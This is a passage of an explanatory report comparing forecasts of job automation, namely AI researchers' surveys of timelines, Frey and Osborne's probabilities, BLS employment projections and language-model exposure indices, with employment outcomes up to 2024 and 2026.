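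In Smith and Anderson's survey, 2 percent of adults said they had lost a job because an employer replaced their position with a machine or program, and 5 percent said they had lost pay or hours for the same reason. Among workers with either experience, 57 percent expected machines to take over their current job, compared with 28 percent of other workers.

### AI researchers put dates on jobs

Walsh's experts sorted jobs into two groups, while Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked for dates. In May and June 2016 they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded, 21 percent of those contacted. The dates are estimates of when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

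Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, Fᵢ(t), which gives the probability that machines can do the job by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n people:

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t),

and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent. This pooled date can be sensitive to who answers. If 60 of 100 researchers were certain of 2030 and the other 40 of 2100, the pooled date would be 2030. Reverse the numbers and it would be 2100. Real answers are more spread out than this, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the pooling involve judgment calls.

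| Task or occupation | Year of 50% chance, from the 2016 survey |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 |
| Truck driver | 2027 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 |
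| Surgeon | 2053 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2059 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on the respondents' region |

Like Pew's workers, the researchers showed the own-job effect. As a group they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Those tasks include AI research, yet the researchers asked about their own occupation put its automation at 2096 at the earliest. In a later round of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, and the most common type of answer was a job in computing or mathematics. The respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have prompted such answers.

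The same oddity appears in the forecasts for the whole economy, where the date was 2061 for "every task" but 2138 for "all occupations". Nobody has a good explanation for this 77-year gap between two questions that sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues put the questions to different people, and those asked about occupations had to think about several particular jobs first, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Whatever the reason, the wording of the question can move the forecast for when AI will take jobs from this century to the next.

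Respondents' dates also changed little with how demanding the definition was. Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 for machines doing most professions as well as a typical person. The 2016 respondents gave the same year for a much harder standard, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues took the similar results as reassurance that their sample was typical. The results could equally mean that researchers had a vague date in mind for "human-level AI" and gave it regardless of the definition.

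### Laundry came late and mathematics early

In the 2016 survey, respondents gave 20 of the 32 specific milestones at least a 50 percent chance of being reached within ten years, by mid-2026. Folding laundry was expected to be one of the first. But when the survey was repeated in late 2023, a year after the expected date, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) still treated laundry folding as a sign of substantial progress to come in robotics. Chatbots, however, were writing creditable school essays by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast.

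The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2016 researchers forecast that AI would match the best students in a competition in 2050 and produce publishable research in 2059. Even in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, they thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The proof of the main result is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The 2016 research milestone also required a machine to come up with the theorems it proved, and to do so routinely. But a student competition is much easier than a major open problem, and researchers had expected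 AI to take until the middle of the century to match even the best students.

A forecast that gives a milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 also leaves some chance of it arriving by 2026, so one early arrival does not prove the forecaster wrong. The order of the milestones is harder to excuse, because researchers expected machines to fold shirts 28 years before they could compete with good mathematics students. Frey and Osborne's scores contain much the same mistake, with originality appearing to give strong protection against automation and dexterity hardly any. The Oxford labels came from people in the same field, so the two should not count as independent failures.

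### How the dates look in late 2026

Researchers' forecasts barely changed for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers from late 2019, put a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence at 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 questions with 738 researchers, and the date for every task was also about 2060. In the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, 2,778 researchers gave 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's date. The date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 sample was larger because it drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to the answers.

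The method was still unreliable because the answers depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers changed their estimate most for the job they knew best, their own, which they now expected to be automated about 22 years earlier. The estimate for surgeons moved about six years earlier and the one for retail salespeople three and a half, while the one for truck drivers hardly moved. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research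 as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it might happen, and those in universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those in the leading companies.

In early 2026 the 2023 survey was still the latest large one of its kind, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), but prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had central estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. In a 2025 survey by the AI Futures Project, described in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His co-founder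 Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

Walsh had concluded in 2017 that the public's expectations about the speed of progress might need dampening. Since then, expert opinion has moved much closer to his non-experts' date of 2039, and Legg and Hassabis have given much earlier dates. This somewhat supports the non-experts, because people who follow AI closely now think the old expert forecasts were too slow, but the outcome is not yet known. Legg and Hassabis also lead a company that is trying to build AGI, so they are closer to Müller and Bostrom's enthusiasts than to a cross-section of the field. Their forecasts are also about cognitive abilities, whereas "most human professions" includes plumbers and nurses. An AI could therefore meet Legg's standard in 2027, years before AI can do most human professions.

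The forecasts for individual jobs can't be checked yet either. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do truck driving by 2027 and retail sales by 2031. Because they were forecasting when automation would be feasible, the number of truck drivers in 2027 will not settle whether they were right.

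## How the early forecasts compare with employment up to 2024

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked whether the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated most automatable had shrunk more than the rest. They compared employment in 2019 and 2024 for 70 occupations, which they grouped using Frey and Osborne's cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.3.

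| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Mean change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

The paper gives the means, and the medians can be calculated from its lists of occupations. The low-risk group did best, as the scores would suggest, but the moderate-risk group did worse than the high-risk group. The low-risk group looks much less safe by the median, because half of its occupations shrank.

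Some occupations with high scores did shrink sharply. Over five years, employment fell 51 percent among telemarketers (0.99), 47 percent among switchboard operators (0.96) and 33 percent among proofreaders (0.84). But it grew 28 percent among industrial truck and tractor operators (0.93), who mostly drive forklifts, and 17 percent among operators of computer-controlled machine tools (0.86). Employment of mathematicians fell 16 percent, although their low score (0.047) implied that their jobs were safe.

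### What the averages hide

The high-risk figure is an unweighted average of the employment changes in 36 occupations, so a tiny occupation counts as much as a huge one. The changes add up to −89 percentage points, which gives an average of about −2.5 percent, reported in the paper as −3. One of the 36 occupations is fashion and photography models, whose employment rose 131 percent. Without them, the average is (−89 − 131) / 35, or about −6.3 percent, which is almost the same as the moderate-risk group's average. The odd result that moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones therefore depends on a single occupation.

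People who work as models also distort the wage figures. Average pay rose 26 percent in the high-risk group, compared with 21 and 22 percent in the other two groups. Without models, whose pay rose 124 percent, the increase in the high-risk group was about 23 percent.

Counting jobs instead of occupations can also change how accurate the forecasts look. Telemarketers, the subject of the most famous correct forecast, fell from 136,900 in 2019 to 67,400 in 2024, a loss of about 70,000 jobs. The forecast for industrial truck and tractor operators was wrong. Their employment grew 28 percent from the 634,700 jobs BLS counted in 2019, adding roughly 180,000 jobs, more than twice the number lost in telemarketing.

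Across all 70 occupations, the rank correlation between Frey and Osborne's scores and the size of the employment loss is about 0.23. Occupations with higher scores tended to have larger losses, but the relationship was weak. This measure does not depend on how extreme the figure for models is. In a random sample of this size, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 6 percent of the time.

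These 70 occupations are not a random sample, though. Broady and colleagues started with the 40 occupations where an AI assistant was most useful and the 40 where it was least useful, then kept those they could match to Frey and Osborne's scores. The sample leaves out all the occupations in between, along with cashiers, heavy truck drivers, retail salespeople and bookkeeping clerks. Those four large occupations account for a good part of the 47 percent, so this comparison doesn't test that figure.

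The selection also affects the low-risk group. Twelve of its 16 occupations are desk or teaching jobs from the high-use end of the list, such as editors, writers and economics teachers, and their employment rose by an average of only 2 percent. Employment in the other four, which are ship engineers, oral surgeons, prosthodontists (dentists who fit replacement teeth) and supervisors of firefighters, rose by an average of 27 percent. So the group's growth comes mostly from a few hands-on jobs that require a lot of training or experience, and it gives little support to Frey and Osborne's belief that creative work was safe.

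The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because it affected many occupations between the two dates for reasons unrelated to automation. Even some forecasts that appear correct are doubtful. Employment of roofers' helpers, who scored 0.72, fell 42 percent, while employment of roofers, who scored 0.90, grew 5 percent. It is hard to think of a machine that would replace the helpers but not the roofers. Broady and colleagues say their figures do not prove that automation or AI caused any of the changes.

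### Jobs where people use AI most

The other half of the Chicago study compares the two ends of the list without using Frey and Osborne's scores. The list ranks occupations by how much of their work Microsoft's Copilot assistant could help with, based on people's conversations with it in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, total employment grew by 335,800, or about 4 percent, in the high-use occupations and fell by about 1 percent in the low-use occupations.

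This result depends heavily on the starting year, though it is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were already destroying the jobs it is good at. Low-use jobs tend to involve physical work, and the pandemic cut their employment by 9.5 percent in 2020, compared with 4.2 percent for high-use jobs. From 2021 to 2024, low-use jobs grew 10 percent and high-use jobs grew between 7 and 8 percent. In 2024 alone, low-use employment rose 2.4 percent while high-use employment fell slightly. A small decline in one year is weak evidence, and the figures by workers' age since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are more informative about AI's effect.

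The 4 percent is also the change in total jobs across the high-use occupations, whereas the figures for the risk groups are averages across occupations. The unweighted average for the high-use occupations is about −0.4 percent, so the larger ones grew but the typical one did not.

The comparison describes which kinds of jobs grew, using hindsight about which ones would suit a chatbot. It does not test a forecast, because the score was built from conversations in 2024 and nobody could have used it in 2019. ChatGPT also did not exist for most of the period.

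### The occupations that writers named as doomed

In a 2022 study for BLS, Handel examined employment in 27 occupations that widely cited works had presented as highly vulnerable to robots and AI. These occupations had 31.2 million jobs in 2008, about a fifth of all US employment. By 2018 their employment had grown 7.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs.

Handel split the list by whether older computing could also have affected the work. Websites and office software posed little threat to ten of the occupations, including truck drivers, janitors and fast food workers, so any harm to them would have to come from the new robots and AI. Employment in these ten grew 13.9 percent. It grew only 2.7 percent in the other 17, including cashiers, telemarketers and travel ticket agents, which had already been competing with older technology. Older computing therefore seems to have held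 back job growth more than the new robots and AI did.

In Pew's 2017 survey, more Americans expected machines to take over fast food work than any other job. But the number of fast food workers grew by almost 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. The respondents were predicting what would happen within their lifetimes, so they may still be right.

Radiologists are a well-known case from outside the BLS figures. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was very pessimistic about the job's prospects over the next five to ten years. Handel used American Medical Association records, which show the number of radiologists mainly treating patients rising from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all doctors fell slightly, from about 4.4 percent in the early 2000s to 4.26 percent in 2019.

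Some occupations on the list did shrink sharply. The number of telemarketers fell 51 percent from 2008 to 2018, and the number of computer programmers fell 41 percent. But both occupations had already lost more than 30 percent of their jobs between 1999 and 2009, before Frey and Osborne made their forecast, so someone who extended the old trend would have predicted both declines. BLS researchers attribute the telemarketing losses mostly to caller ID and "do not call" registries, which let people opt out of sales calls, and the programming losses mostly to offshoring. If they are right, Frey and Osborne correctly predicted the decline in telemarketing but were largely wrong about its cause, at least up to 2018.

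Handel also worked out how unusual a collapse of this size would be across the economy. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter each decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in 20 years. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9 percent of the jobs in 1999. Handel treats Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, which Frey and Osborne never claimed. The comparison is still useful because many readers took the figure that way. That forecast would have required typical occupations to shrink as fast as this small minority did.

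Famous examples are also not a fair sample of exposed occupations, and 2008 to 2018 is early for a test of modern AI. The study does show that the occupations writers cited as evidence of coming widespread job losses were not, as a group, losing jobs at the time.

### How BLS makes its projections

Unlike Frey and Osborne's scores, BLS projections predict the size of each occupation. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes the procedure:

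1. Project the population, the size of the economy and the share of people in the labor force.
2. Project how much consumers and foreign buyers will want from each industry, and how much will come from imports.
3. Estimate how many workers each industry will need to produce its output.
4. Divide each industry's workers among occupations, starting from the mix it employs now and allowing for expected changes.

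Flight attendants, for example, made up 25.8 percent of airline workers in 2019 and ticket agents 13.9 percent, so a projection of airline employment largely determines the projections for both occupations.

Atalay gives an example with two industries, manufacturing and services, that each employ half of all workers. Half of manufacturing workers are production workers and services employ none, so production workers make up 25 percent of the workforce. If manufacturing shrinks to 20 percent of employment, their share of the workforce falls to 10 percent (0.5 × 0.2) without any change in how factories operate. If automation also cuts their share of manufacturing jobs from 50 to 40 percent, they fall to 8 percent of the workforce (0.4 × 0.2). Most of the decline in this example comes from the shrinking industry rather than from automation, and a task-based score does not account for industry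 at all.

BLS is deliberately cautious about technology. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the method assumes that technology and productivity will keep improving at about their historical pace. BLS defends this assumption on the grounds that employers take time to work out how to use new tools, but acknowledges that AI could make progress faster than in the past. Its economists adjust for a new technology only where there is convincing evidence. BLS says the projections describe what to expect if its assumptions hold, and are not meant as forecasts.

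Telemarketing shows what this caution can cost.

| Period of the BLS projection | Projected change in telemarketers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | −11% | −51% |
| 2010–20 | +7% | Down by almost half |
| 2019–29 | −14% | −51% by 2024 |

BLS expected 117,500 telemarketers to remain in 2029, but by 2024 there were only 67,400. Frey and Osborne had complained that BLS projections lag behind technology, and for telemarketers the projections did lag behind the decline, whatever its cause. The three projections cover overlapping periods, so their errors are not independent, but each time BLS expected the decline to level off and it did not.

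### BLS against Frey and Osborne

One occupation is too little evidence to choose between two methods. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared them across 100 groups of related occupations, using the change in each group's share of the workforce between 2010 and 2019, before the pandemic. The comparison uses R², the percentage of the variation in these changes that a predictor accounts for.

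| Predictor | Variation in growth explained, 2010–19 |
|---|---|
| BLS projections from 2010 | 25.6% |
| Frey and Osborne's scores | 18.5% |
| An index of how easily work could move abroad | 6.5% |
| BLS projections and Frey and Osborne's scores together | 33.9% |

The BLS projections did better than Frey and Osborne's scores, but not by much, even though Frey and Osborne used only nine ratings of abilities and skills and no economic data. The BLS projections alone explained about 26 percent of the variation, and adding the scores raised that to 34 percent.

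In Atalay's regression, an occupation group with an automation score of 0 would have gained about 10 percent in its share of employment over the nine years, and one with a score of 1 would have lost about 12 percent. So occupations at the top of Frey and Osborne's ranking did shrink relative to the rest, but they lost only around an eighth of their share. Frey and Osborne gave no dates that would make this a failed forecast, but the decline was much smaller than most people pictured when they read "99 percent".

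The scores may have worked only because they identified routine jobs, which had already been declining for decades. They had a correlation of 0.79 with a standard measure of how routine each occupation is, and Coelli and Borland found that they added no useful information after accounting for routineness. Atalay did not run that test, so the 34 percent may show only that BLS gave too little weight to the existing decline of routine jobs. The result is good evidence that the ranking contained information about the 2010s, but much weaker evidence that Frey and Osborne foresaw anything new about AI.

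The weak correlation in the Chicago study doesn't show that the scores stopped working after 2019, because the study is too different from Atalay's. Atalay used broad occupational groups from the whole economy, and notes that every predictor did worse with narrower occupations. The Chicago study used narrow occupations from two ends of a list, over a period that included the pandemic.

### BLS against a rule with no insight

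BLS correctly predicted whether employment would grow or shrink from 2014 to 2024 for 86 percent of the 22 major occupational groups, such as health care support or construction. This is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 of the 22 gained jobs.

The 86 percent also isn't clear evidence of improvement over the 78 percent that BLS reported for 2006 to 2016. BLS treated redefined occupations differently in the newer evaluation, and the Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) attributes the higher figure to such differences in method.

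A stricter test compares the projections with the naive model in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share of jobs. For each detailed occupation, BLS took the gap between the predicted and actual share, ignored its sign, and added up the gaps:

total error = Σ |predicted share − actual share|.

The errors in occupations' shares of employment added up to 19.6 percentage points for the BLS projections and 21.1 for the naive model, which assumed no change. Shares that are too high in some occupations must be offset by shares that are too low in others, so half of each total is the percentage of workers the method put in the wrong occupation. That was 9.8 percent for BLS and 10.6 percent for the naive model. BLS's analysis of industries, trade and technology reduced the error by about 7 percent. BLS was closer on 475 occupations and the naive model on 345.

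BLS did considerably better than the naive model for some broad groups. It predicted much of the relative decline in office work, with an error of 1.44 points against the naive model's 2.07, and in factory production, with an error of 0.29 points against 0.84. Automation had long been reducing jobs in both areas. But in health care support, the naive model's assumption of no change was almost exactly right, while BLS missed by nearly half a point.

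The naive model assumed no shift between occupations, so its 10.6 percent error is the net shift over ten years from all causes, including technology, trade, aging and the pandemic. A net figure doesn't measure displacement, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation was emptying half of all occupations during that decade. Total employment grew 12.9 percent, about twice the 6.5 percent that BLS had projected.

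For 2008 to 2018, BLS correctly projected which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole only 52 percent of the time.

### Direction is easier than size

Local employment is even harder to forecast. For the Cleveland Fed, Fee and Dunne checked projections for 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024. They compared the national BLS projections, the states' own projections and a simple rule that assumed each occupation would keep growing as it had from 2009 to 2014.

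| Method | Direction correct | Average error, in percentage points of growth | Correlation with actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National BLS projections | About 60% | 28.2 | 0.23 |
| State projections | About 60% | 28.5 | 0.27 |
| Past trend | About 50% | 34.7 | 0.04 |

An average error of 28 points is very large when the average occupation grew by 8.3 percent. The trend rule's average forecast was 8.7 percent, closer to the actual figure than either of the others, but the rule was almost useless for predicting which occupations would grow.

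The forecasts for heavy truck drivers were among the furthest off. Employment grew faster than projected in every state. The state projections came closest, but growth still exceeded them by more than 15 percentage points on average. Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a score of 0.79. Even a forecast that ignored driverless trucks, the standard example of imminent job loss for most of that decade, would have predicted too few drivers.

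Massenkoff took a less favorable view of the BLS projections than Fee and Dunne did. In a March 2026 paper for Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, Massenkoff and McCrory write that the projections have usually got the direction right but "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends". In *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the economics podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, Massenkoff said that BLS got the direction right nearly 70 percent of the time. Massenkoff also said that occupations in the top third of projected growth grew by an average of 57 percent over two decades, while those in the bottom third grew by 12 percent.

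The BLS projections do separate strong occupations from weak ones, but Massenkoff argues that extending the old trend would do nearly as well. That method did badly in Fee and Dunne's test, perhaps because of the trend they used. It covers only five years and begins in 2009, at the bottom of a deep recession, so it mixes the recovery with any lasting change. It also comes from single states, where employment in small occupations fluctuates a lot. A longer national trend should be harder for the projections to beat. The third of occupations with the lowest projections still grew on average, so a low BLS projection has more often meant slow growth than disappearance.

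Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, argues that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The most extreme example is data scientists, whose employment grew 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent. Heppner thinks there were early signs of that demand. BLS also expected the long decline in secretary jobs to level off and retail sales jobs to hold steady, but retail sales jobs declined after 2014.

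The 27 occupations in Handel's study fit this pattern, though less strongly. BLS had projected that the group would grow 7.8 percent from 2008 to 2018, and it grew 7.5 percent. The group projection was close because the errors for individual occupations canceled out. Here are some of the individual projections.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Laborers and material movers | −1% | +27% |
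| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| Travel ticket agents | +8% | −20% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |

Across the 26 occupations with both projected and actual figures, BLS projected an average change of about 10 percent, up or down, and the actual change averaged about 16 percent. BLS got the direction right for 16 of the occupations. It projected moderate changes for almost all of them, but there were both large increases and large decreases.

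This follows fairly naturally from the method, because a cautious forecaster who is unsure whether an occupation will boom or collapse will project something in between, which usually keeps the average error small. But it also means that BLS projections give poor early warning of a sudden collapse. Heppner suggests that BLS should publish ranges of uncertainty and require a strong reason before projecting a break from an established trend. The second rule would have helped a great deal with telemarketers, but not with interpreters and translators, whose numbers grew 49 percent from 2008 to 2018 and then fell 9 percent from 2019 to 2024.

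## 2018 to 2026: exposure indices for machine learning and language models

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do a whole job, using any equipment that researchers could foresee. Most exposure indices published since 2018 estimate only how far one kind of technology could help with each task or ability in a job. These indices rank occupations very differently, and several jobs that looked safest in 2013 are now among the most exposed.

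### Three indices from before ChatGPT

In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published a rubric for judging whether a task suits machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. They crowdsourced ratings of O*NET's tasks and averaged them for each occupation, giving more weight to the more important tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues caution that the ratings came from people who are not experts in machine learning. They also found that the average scores were about equally high in every major occupational group, so the rubric hardly separated office jobs from manual ones, even though it distinguished between individual tasks.

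Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their index on abilities instead of tasks. They took expert assessments of AI's progress in applications such as image recognition and language modeling from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to link each application to the human abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score is the average strength of the links between its abilities and AI, weighted by how important each ability is to the job.

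If the online crowd rates the link between AI and oral comprehension at 0.8, and the link between AI and arm-hand steadiness at 0.2, a job in which comprehension is four times as important as steadiness scores (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68. A job with the opposite balance scores 0.32. So while experts judged how fast the technology was moving, the crowd's ratings largely determined which jobs scored as most exposed to it.

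Michael Webb (2020) measured exposure using patent text instead of human raters. Webb found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", and extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease". The more often such pairs appear in an O*NET task, the higher the task's exposure score. Anyone can trace how a task got its score, but matching words can miss their meaning. A patent also shows only that somebody invented something, not that it works well enough for an employer to buy it.

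The methods produced very different lists. Webb's most exposed occupations include astronomers, marine engineers and water treatment plant operators, while Felten and colleagues' include genetic counselors, actuaries and budget analysts. Although both indices are supposed to measure exposure to AI, Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between them, so they share about 10 percent of their variance.

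### The β score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the index that most later studies use. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, considered large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They rated each O*NET task by whether a model would let a worker finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality:

- 1 if the language model alone could do this
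- 0.5 if it would take additional software built around the model, including tools for handling images
- 0 otherwise

An occupation's β score is the average of its tasks' ratings. The ratings are based on speed, so a task can be rated 1 even if a person still has to start it, check the result and answer for any mistakes.

Eloundou and colleagues labeled many of the tasks and activities themselves, including those that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity. Annotators with experience reviewing OpenAI's models labeled the rest, and GPT-4 also rated every task. The annotators knew what the models could do, but they came from a narrow range of occupations and usually could not see which job an activity belonged to. For example, the O*NET activity "executing sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks by hand and an online merchant who e-mails a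 confirmation.

People and GPT-4 gave the same β rating 65.6 percent of the time. They agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a language model alone could halve the time a task takes, but each answered yes for only about 15 percent of tasks, so random answers in those proportions would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a slightly different version of the rubric, it repeated its β rating on only 76 percent of tasks. Much of this noise cancels out when ratings are averaged over an occupation's tasks, and the human and GPT-4 scores for occupations are fairly close.

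One of the raters behind the β score is therefore a language model assessing what language models can do.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

The rating of 0.5 matters more than it may seem. Take an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, four rated 1, three rated 0.5 and three rated 0. Its β score is

(4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.55.

The score is 0.4 if the three tasks that need extra software get no credit, 0.55 if they get half credit, and 0.7 if they get full credit. In general it is 0.4 + 0.3δ, where δ is the credit, from 0 to 1. An analyst who calls occupations "highly exposed" above 0.5 would include this one if those tasks get half or full credit.

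For the same reason, a β score is not quite the share of tasks that AI could speed up. A job might score 0.5 because a chatbot already helps with half of its tasks and is useless for the rest, or because AI could speed up every task but only with software that has yet to be built.

Eloundou and colleagues calculated all three versions, and called the lowest α, the middle one β and the highest ζ. By the human ratings, 3 percent of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed under α, and up to 49 percent have at least half exposed under ζ. The figure for β is about 19 percent. They did not predict when employers would adopt the technology.

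In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much this choice matters. They had seven free-to-download language models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Before rating a task, each model received news and research passages about it and some facts about the workplace. One version of the resulting index weights the seven models equally, and a second weights them to fit how people use Anthropic's Claude. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

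| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 β ratings | 2026 index, equal weights | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2026 ratings put more workers above the line than the 2023 ratings do when tasks that need extra software or image tools get no credit, but far fewer when those tasks get full credit. GPT-4 had placed 41.4 percent of tasks in those categories, while the new models placed only 12 to 24 percent there. But six of the seven new models rated more tasks as ones AI could speed up directly than GPT-4 had. Almost all of the difference in overall exposure therefore comes from the tasks that need extra tools.

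Mouchel and colleagues conclude that evidence cannot settle how much weight an exposure index should give to software that has not been built, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That is true, but some software that was hypothetical in 2023 now exists. The 2026 instructions describe an AI system that can browse the web and use office programs, whereas the 2023 raters had a text chatbot in mind. Mouchel and colleagues changed the instructions, the models and the prompts together, so their comparison cannot separate progress in AI from stricter grading.

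Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version fitted to Claude use, general pediatricians fell from 0.48 in the 2023 ratings to 0.05, and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The overall order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the old and new scores, but an old score can still be badly out of date for a single job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the original scores as a measure of what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023, and researchers were still using them in 2026.

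### How the ranking of jobs turned over

The biggest change in the ranking had already come between the 2013 scores and the language-model scores. For two of the occupations below, the β column shows the average for the wider group, taken from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026).

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability, 2013 | β score, 2023 |
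|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.83 (human ratings) |
| Software developers, applications | 0.04 | 0.74 (all computer and mathematical jobs) |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 1.00 (GPT-4's ratings) |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.96 (GPT-4's ratings) |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.07 (all construction and extraction jobs) |

Routine office work stayed near the top of the rankings. Tax preparers scored 0.99 in 2013, and ten years later the human raters thought a language model with suitable software could speed up all their tasks. Creative and technical jobs rose in the rankings, while manual jobs fell.

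Pay shows the same reversal across the whole economy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated the correlation between each index and the median wage of occupations. It is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's scores, so lower-paid jobs tended to be rated more automatable. It is close to zero (−0.07) for Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's, 0.27 for Webb's, 0.54 for Felten and colleagues' and 0.42 for β. Education follows the same pattern. Frey and Osborne had predicted more automation in occupations that need less education, but Eloundou and colleagues found no workers with a β score above 0.5 in the occupations that need the least preparation, compared with 35 percent of workers in those that typically need a bachelor's degree.

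Writing and programming rose in the rankings because the raters of 2023 disagreed with Frey and Osborne about what computers can do. Frey and Osborne's model treated originality as protection against automation, but the raters had watched language models write essays and code. Manual jobs fell mostly because β covers only language models, whereas Frey and Osborne considered robots and every other kind of equipment. A low β score for roofers means that a chatbot would help little with their work, and it leaves open whether Frey and Osborne were wrong about machines that could do roofing.

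Eloundou and colleagues found that Frey and Osborne's scores had a slightly negative relationship with the human β ratings in a regression that controlled for seven other measures, including how routine a job is. The simple correlation between the two sets of scores may well be different, since routine office work ranks high in both. Together, the older measures explained roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the new scores, so much of the information needed to rank jobs by exposure to language models existed before 2023. But some of the measures, such as those for robots and routine manual work, had to count negatively, and knowing that would have taken some foresight.

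Indices made for language models agree with each other much better than the older ones did. Schaal had three AI models rate tasks on general features, such as how much data exists to learn from and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. The resulting index correlates at 0.72 with β. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates whether AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also puts computer and mathematical jobs first, office jobs second and construction last. It is encouraging that different questions give similar results, but most of these indices rely on the same O*NET task lists and on language models as raters, so they could share the same mistakes.

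### Exposure compared with actual use

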